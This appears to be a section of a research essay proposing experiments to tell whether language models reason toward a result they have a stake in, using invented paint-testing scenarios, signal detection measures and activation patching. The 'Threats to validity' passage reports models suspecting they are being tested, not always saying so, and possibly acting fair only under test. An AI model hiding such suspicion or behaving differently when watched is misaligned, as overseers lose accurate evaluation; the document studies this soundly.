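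*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) examined this influence inside the network. Models answered related questions as if responding to an opinion survey, with no instruction to be consistent. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that linked each answer to the next. Removing it left at most 14 per cent of the link, while 16 of 19 instruction-tuned models still gave the same answers to at least 90 per cent of questions asked on their own. Much of the link therefore seems to be separate from what a model needs to answer a single question. But the link could arise without any wish to be consistent. Someone who tells a pollster that chess is a sport will probably say the same about bridge, because they are using the word broadly, and a model playing that person could carry over the same meaning.

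## Which experiments would separate a real analogue from a resemblance?

Suppose a language model is asked to judge whether a new paint protects steel from salt water. In half of the runs, the prompt says that the harbour project the model is helping with can go ahead only if the paint works, and in the other half only if it fails. Every prompt also says that a laboratory will test the paint next week, and that the result will decide whether the project goes ahead, whatever the model writes. The experimenter has invented the paint, the harbour and all the evidence.

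If a model judges a paint more favourably when the prompt says a project needs it to work, the model may have something like a directional goal, but there are other possible explanations. It might rely on a prior belief that engineers wouldn't plan a project around a bad paint. It might take the sentence about the project as a hint about what its reader wants to hear, and follow it as an instruction. The words "the paint works" in the prompt might make similar words more likely in the answer. Or the model might recognise a psychology experiment and produce the result that such experiments usually find.

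### What each explanation predicts

The experimenter can change five things. First, they can reverse the goal by switching which result the project needs. Second, they can vary ambiguity by writing two versions of each report, only one of which leaves room for an excuse, such as that somebody had cleaned the rusty plates badly before painting them. Models with no stake in the result should find both versions equally convincing, because any influence could more easily sway a model's judgement of a weaker report. Third, they can change authorship by attributing the same favourable note about the paint either to the model or to a stranger. Fourth, they can edit the model's reasoning, replacing its favourable points with equally accurate unfavourable ones, and then have it answer. Fifth, they can place an accuracy instruction before or after the evidence, with a neutral sentence in the other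 position.

| Explanation | Reverse the goal | Remove the excuse | Change who wrote the note | Edit the reasoning | Add an accuracy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional goal | Judgement reverses | Effect shrinks | No change | Answer follows the new points | Effect shrinks, especially if the instruction comes first |
| Prior belief | No change, if the stake isn't evidence | No change | No change, if both authors seem equally reliable | Answer changes as far as the new points deserve | Little change in either position |
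| Instruction following | Reverses in whatever the instruction seems to cover | No change | No change | Answer stays the same | Effect shrinks in either position, if accuracy seems to have priority |
| Text in context | Follows the wording, even if the stake is a stranger's | No change | No change | Answer follows the new text, relevant or not | Depends on how close the instruction is to the answer |
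| Imitation of a known study | Reverses if it did in the study | Shrinks if it did in the study | Changes if it did in the study | Answer stays at the known result | Matches the study |

*Predicted results of each manipulation.*

Removing the excuse separates the explanations best, since only a directional goal with a justification constraint, or an imitation of one, predicts that the effect would shrink. A directional goal that didn't need justification would have the same effect without the excuse. The prediction about authorship assumes that the goal concerns the paint. If the model also had a goal of having been right, it would defend its own note more than a stranger's, but Xiao and Yu did not detect this in search agents.

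Several explanations could be true at once, so the sizes of the effects matter as well as their directions. If a stranger's stake shifts the model's judgement by six points and a stake for the model's own project shifts it by ten, the text alone probably accounts for more than half of the ten-point shift.

### Threshold and discrimination

A model with a stake in a paint may demand more evidence before it reports a fault, or it may have become worse at telling good paints from bad ones. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two changes. It assigns each case a strength, which can be the strength of an argument, as *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* explains. A person answers "yes" when the strength exceeds a threshold, called the criterion, so demanding more evidence means raising the criterion. Sensitivity is the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart, and it falls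 as their strengths overlap more.

Accuracy alone can hide a model's bias toward one choice. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined a test of whether models use a software tool when they should. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini scored almost the same (0.65 and 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5). But Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it on most questions, including many where it shouldn't have.

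Suppose the experimenter gives a model reports on 100 paints that fail and 100 that work, and the model flags the ones it expects to fail. The hit rate *H* is the share of failing paints that it flags, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of working paints that it flags. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A higher *d*′ means better discrimination. A higher criterion *c* means that the model needs more evidence before it flags a paint.

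| Condition | Failing paints flagged | Working paints flagged | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 84 | 16 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Stake moves only the criterion | 69 | 7 | 1.97 | 0.49 |
| Stake also lowers *d*′ | 50 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

*Invented data, with 100 paints of each kind.*

In the second row, the model misses more failures than it did without a stake but raises fewer false alarms, as it would if it had only started requiring more evidence before flagging a failure. In the third row, it misses half the failures and raises as many false alarms as it did without a stake. It is using less of the information, perhaps because it didn't open the documents it needed to tell the paints apart.

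A shift in someone's decision criterion, meaning how readily they give one answer over another, doesn't prove a motive. In *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether lines were long or short. They added arrowheads that make lines look longer or shorter, penalised one kind of mistake more heavily, or changed how often long lines appeared. All three shifted the criterion. But when people reproduced the line's length, only the arrowheads had a clear effect, so the penalties seem to have changed people's answers without changing what they saw.

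Models also move their criterion when they are told that something is common. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text, and told them how common AI texts were. Most models trained as assistants adjusted their answers more than Bayes' rule requires, while models without that training adjusted them less. In the paint experiment, a sentence that made failures seem rare could therefore shift a model's answers in a way that looks like a wish for the paint to work.

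Researchers can also move the criterion by intervening directly on the network. Dong and colleagues pushed four models' internal activity towards answers in favour of acting, then trained an ordinary copy of each model to imitate the pushed version. Although none of the copies had anything to gain, all four became more likely to act, with no significant change in sensitivity.

A lower *d*′ doesn't prove a motive either. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* attributes people's poorer discrimination between true and false headlines to haste. Headlines that suited their politics only made them readier to answer "true". *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* likewise found that agreeing with a statement's politics had a large effect on how readily people believed it (about 0.66) but only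 slightly improved how well they told true statements from false (about 0.08). So if models resemble people, a directional goal should mostly move the criterion, meaning how readily the model answers "true", but several rival explanations predict the same shift.

The formulas assume that strength varies equally among both kinds of case, but language models violate this assumption. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models and found that the spread for one kind of case was only 0.52 to 0.84 times the spread for the other. When the spreads differ, the simple *d*′ can change even if only the threshold has moved.

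This may have happened in Zhou (2026), *FearCaut-Qwen*. Zhou had a model inspect photographs of 65 buildings taken after earthquakes, and pushed its internal activity towards a pattern linked to fear. The share of unsafe buildings that it flagged rose from 27 to 76 per cent. The criterion fell by 1.5 and *d*′ by 0.5, so the model seems to have become both more cautious and less discerning. But a moved threshold alone would explain both changes if the spread among the other buildings was 0.72 times the spread among the unsafe ones. That ratio is within Cacioli's range, though Cacioli tested different models on factual questions. An experimenter can check for this by asking the model to rate its confidence on a scale, which gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate at several thresholds.

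This analysis is possible only if the experimenter knows the right answers. We can't calculate *d*′ for So's profit experiment, for instance, because nothing determines whether the fictional factory was dangerous.

### Thaler's design for a language model

Thaler told people that the truth was above or below their own median estimate. A Bayesian would have no reason to trust one message more than the other, but people thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. They rated messages about neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, in between.

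The same test could work on a model. Suppose 200 steel plates with the new paint have spent a year in the sea. The model reads some background in a prompt that gives it no stake in the result, then estimates how likely it is that more than 40, 50 or 60 plates rusted. It answers 70, 50 and 30 per cent, so the experimenter uses 50.5 as its median. Thaler's calculation also requires that the true number differ from the median, and it must here because the number of rusted plates is a whole number.

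In a new conversation, the model is given the same background with a stake added. It is told that a coin toss chose between two gauges, one always right and the other always wrong, and that the chosen gauge reads either "fewer than 50.5" or "more than 50.5". It then estimates the probability that the reading came from the accurate gauge.

| Stake | Trust in "fewer" | Trust in "more" |
|---|---|---|
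| None | 52% | 48% |
| Project needs the paint to work | 60% | 40% |
| Project needs the paint to fail | 44% | 56% |

*Invented results. Fewer rusty plates means that the paint worked better.*

A Bayesian whose true median was 50.5 would answer 50 per cent every time. The first row suggests that the model treats "fewer" as slightly more likely, and this error should affect the other rows in the same way. The stakes move its trust by another 8 points in opposite directions. Counting an earlier belief twice can't explain the difference in trust between the two stakes, because the background is the same in both cases.

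The model has to give its median before it learns the stake. If the stake came first, a wish for the paint to work might lower the median to 40. The gauge would then report whether the truth was above or below 40, and the effect of the wish could cancel out. Asking for the median again after the stake would show whether the stake had changed the model's estimate for the plates or only its trust in the gauge.

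The model's probabilities for "more" and "fewer" should also add up to 100 per cent and hardly change when the experimenter rewords the question. This is a demanding requirement, because the models Atwell and colleagues tested were typically inconsistent by far more than the 8 points at issue here. The experimenter could use practice questions with no stake to find models that are consistent enough, but would still need many different cases.

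The facts must be unfamiliar, or the model may recall the answer from training. The stake must also not be evidence about the paint, so the prompt could say that a coin toss decided which result the project needs. If the model accepts this, it can't treat the project's plans as a sign that engineers trust the paint.

Even then, the model might give an answer meant to please the project team. Telling it that only accuracy counts may help, but the experimenter should also run a version in which the project belongs to strangers who will never see the answer.

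### Looking for a goal inside the network

Probes can show that a network contains information about the stake, but not that the model uses it. Mirtaheri and Belkin also left open whether models use the information about their hints. Laubrock found that probes could distinguish true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model tested, but several models' answers didn't reflect that information.

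Laubrock used activation patching, which copies internal states from one version of a model into another, to find out what affected the answers. Copying the states from just after the statement changed how well the second version answered. A probe couldn't have shown this, because it reads the states without changing them.

Zhou distinguishes between reading a pattern, removing it to see whether a behaviour stops, and adding it to see whether the behaviour appears. These tests can give different results. Zhou's model needed certain neurons to recognise emotions in photographs, but those neurons played no part in the effect on its building inspections. That effect came from a pattern spread across the network.

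In the paint experiment, the researcher would look for a pattern that differs between runs in which the project needs the paint to work and runs in which it needs the paint to fail. They would then copy the pattern from one run into the other without changing the prompt. If the pattern acts as a goal, the model should open different documents and raise different objections, and its conclusion should change as a result. To test whether the choice of documents causes the change in conclusion, the researcher can copy the pattern again but give the model the same documents as before. If the conclusion no longer changes, the pattern was acting through the choice of documents.

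The pattern might encode only the answer "the paint works", so the researcher should also try it on a new case where the project benefits from a failure, such as that of a rival's paint. The pattern should make the model judge the rival's paint more harshly if it encodes the goal, and more favorably if it encodes only the answer.

Work on sycophancy suggests that such patterns may not carry over well. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a pattern taken from opinion questions changed how often Llama 3.1 8B agreed with users' opinions by 59 per cent, while a pattern taken from factual questions changed it by only 19 per cent. In Gemma 3 12B, however, patterns carried over about equally well in both directions. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) adds that a pattern can change a behaviour without being specific to it. For example, a pattern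 that makes a model agree with everything will also make it agree with good evidence.

*Resist and Update* (2026) describes a more selective method, which replaces only the part of the model's internal state that carries social pressure and keeps the part that carries legitimate evidence. Its tasks are built so that the correct probability is known. If researchers could replace only the part that carries a stake, the model should stop favouring the project's side but still respond to good evidence for it.

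### Threats to validity

Language models have read about many of the experiments that psychologists would like to repeat on them. Bose ran textbook versions of classic experiments alongside versions with the same structure but invented content, and got a different answer for each of the five effects tested. Questionnaires have the same problem. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires and found that the models could recall the questions and adjust their answers to reach a particular score.

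Comparing textbook cases with invented ones is a safer check than asking a model whether it recognises the study, because recognition doesn't tell us where a result came from. In *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), two models usually recognised the trust game, in which one player decides how much money to send to another, but failed to reproduce what people do in it. GPT-OSS 120B reproduced the results of a different study without recognising it.

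The effects of small differences in wording can also look like caution or bias. Dong and colleagues asked models both whether using a tool was wise and whether it was a mistake, so that "no" had opposite meanings. Four of the 16 models tested this way had seemed reluctant to act mainly because they tended to answer "no". The other twelve were still reluctant after the researchers corrected for this tendency. A paint experiment needs to include both "Will it work?" and "Will it fail?" for the same reason.

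Many of these studies use one model to rate another's answers, which can work well for simple questions. Two people also rated 100 answers from the profit experiment, and the panel of models agreed with each person about whether an answer was permissive at least as well as the two people agreed with each other. Hiding the reasoning from the panel hardly changed the main effect. Whether reasoning is motivated is harder to judge, because a goal, a belief and an instruction can all lead to the same text. Experimenters can avoid some of this difficulty by asking for numbers and fixed choices, and by not telling the raters which stake the model had.

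Newer models often suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, *claude fable 5*, reports that Claude Mythos 5 suspected this at significant rates and didn't always say so. A model that suspects it is being tested for bias might take care to look fair, so an experiment could miss a goal that affects the model's ordinary work.

A model that suspects it is being tested might give the researchers the bias they seem to be looking for. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that amplifying features linked to sycophancy in GPT-OSS 20B made it more aware of being evaluated, about as much as amplifying features linked to scheming. Researchers can add signs of a test to some runs at random and see whether they change the effect of the stake. This is better than leaving out runs in which the model mentions a test, which won't solve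 the problem if the model often suspects one without saying so.

### A combined protocol

The following experiment would follow a possible goal from the prompt, through the search and the written reasoning, to the conclusion.

1. **Cases.** Write several hundred cases about invented products, half of which work. Each case has six documents on each side. Write one version with an excuse for the unwelcome evidence and one without, and keep only the pairs that models with no stake find equally convincing.
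2. **Starting estimates.** With no stake in the prompt, ask for the model's median and check that its probabilities are coherent.
3. **Stake.** Tell the model that a coin toss decided whether its project needs the product to work or to fail. In other runs, give it no stake, or describe the same stake but say that it belongs to a stranger. In a further set, instruct it to argue for the product, which shows what obedience looks like.
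4. **Search.** Let the model take eight actions, each a search or the opening of one document. Record its queries, what it opens and when it stops. Then give exactly the same documents to a fresh copy with the opposite stake.
5. **Justification.** Stop some runs just before the answer and replace the reasoning with what a copy with the opposite stake wrote about the same documents.
6. **Conclusion.** Ask for a probability, for a yes-or-no answer in one of the two wordings, or for trust in a gauge. The model should learn which of these it has to give only after reading the evidence, just as Sánchez-Fuenzalida's participants didn't know whether they would have to judge a line or reproduce it.
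7. **Accuracy instruction.** Repeat the experiment with this instruction before the evidence, after it, or absent.
8. **Internal states.** In models whose weights are available, copy the pattern linked to the stake between runs.

The fresh copy in step 4 separates the stake's effect on the search from its effect on the reading. If the copy reaches roughly the same conclusion as the first run, the stake acted mainly through the choice of documents. If it reaches the opposite conclusion from the same documents, the stake affected how the model interpreted them. The record of when the model stopped would also help to separate Kunda's account from Kruglanski's. The experimenter could take two runs with opposite stakes and compare the first documents each opened, before either had stopped. On Kunda's account these should already differ, while on Kruglanski's they should be much the same.

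A prompt may be a poor way to give a model a stake, so the experimenter should repeat the study with two copies of a model trained on opposite rewards, as Howe and Carroll did. The training cases should cover a different subject from the test, and the test prompts shouldn't mention any goal. Training could also change what the copies believe about products in general, and comparing their medians before they see the evidence would reveal this.

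Testing more cases matters more than repeating each case many times, because a hundred runs on one report mostly repeat the same reading of it. The experimenter should also decide in advance which comparisons to test, since with this many conditions some will differ by chance.

It would be good evidence for an analogue if changing the model's stake in the answer changed which sources it opened, which objections it raised and what probabilities it gave, and if the effect shrank when the model no longer had an excuse for favoring one answer. Copying the associated internal pattern into the model should then produce the same changes without changing the prompt.

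Other results would count against a real analogue. If a stranger's stake has as much effect as the model's own, the words in the prompt are enough to explain the bias. If the stake changes the yes-or-no answers but not the probabilities, the model has probably moved its threshold or followed a hint. If the answer stays the same when the experimenter replaces the documents and the reasoning, the model's original reasoning was a rationalisation. If the effect is just as large without the excuse, that would show that the model doesn't need a justification, though something cruder than Kunda's directional goal may still be biasing it.

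A model might also show no effect. This would mean little if it had ignored the sentence about the project, so the experimenter should ask it afterwards which result the project needed. If it answers correctly and can argue for either side when told to, but searches and judges the same way whichever result its project needs, then having a stake in the result hasn't given it a directional goal.
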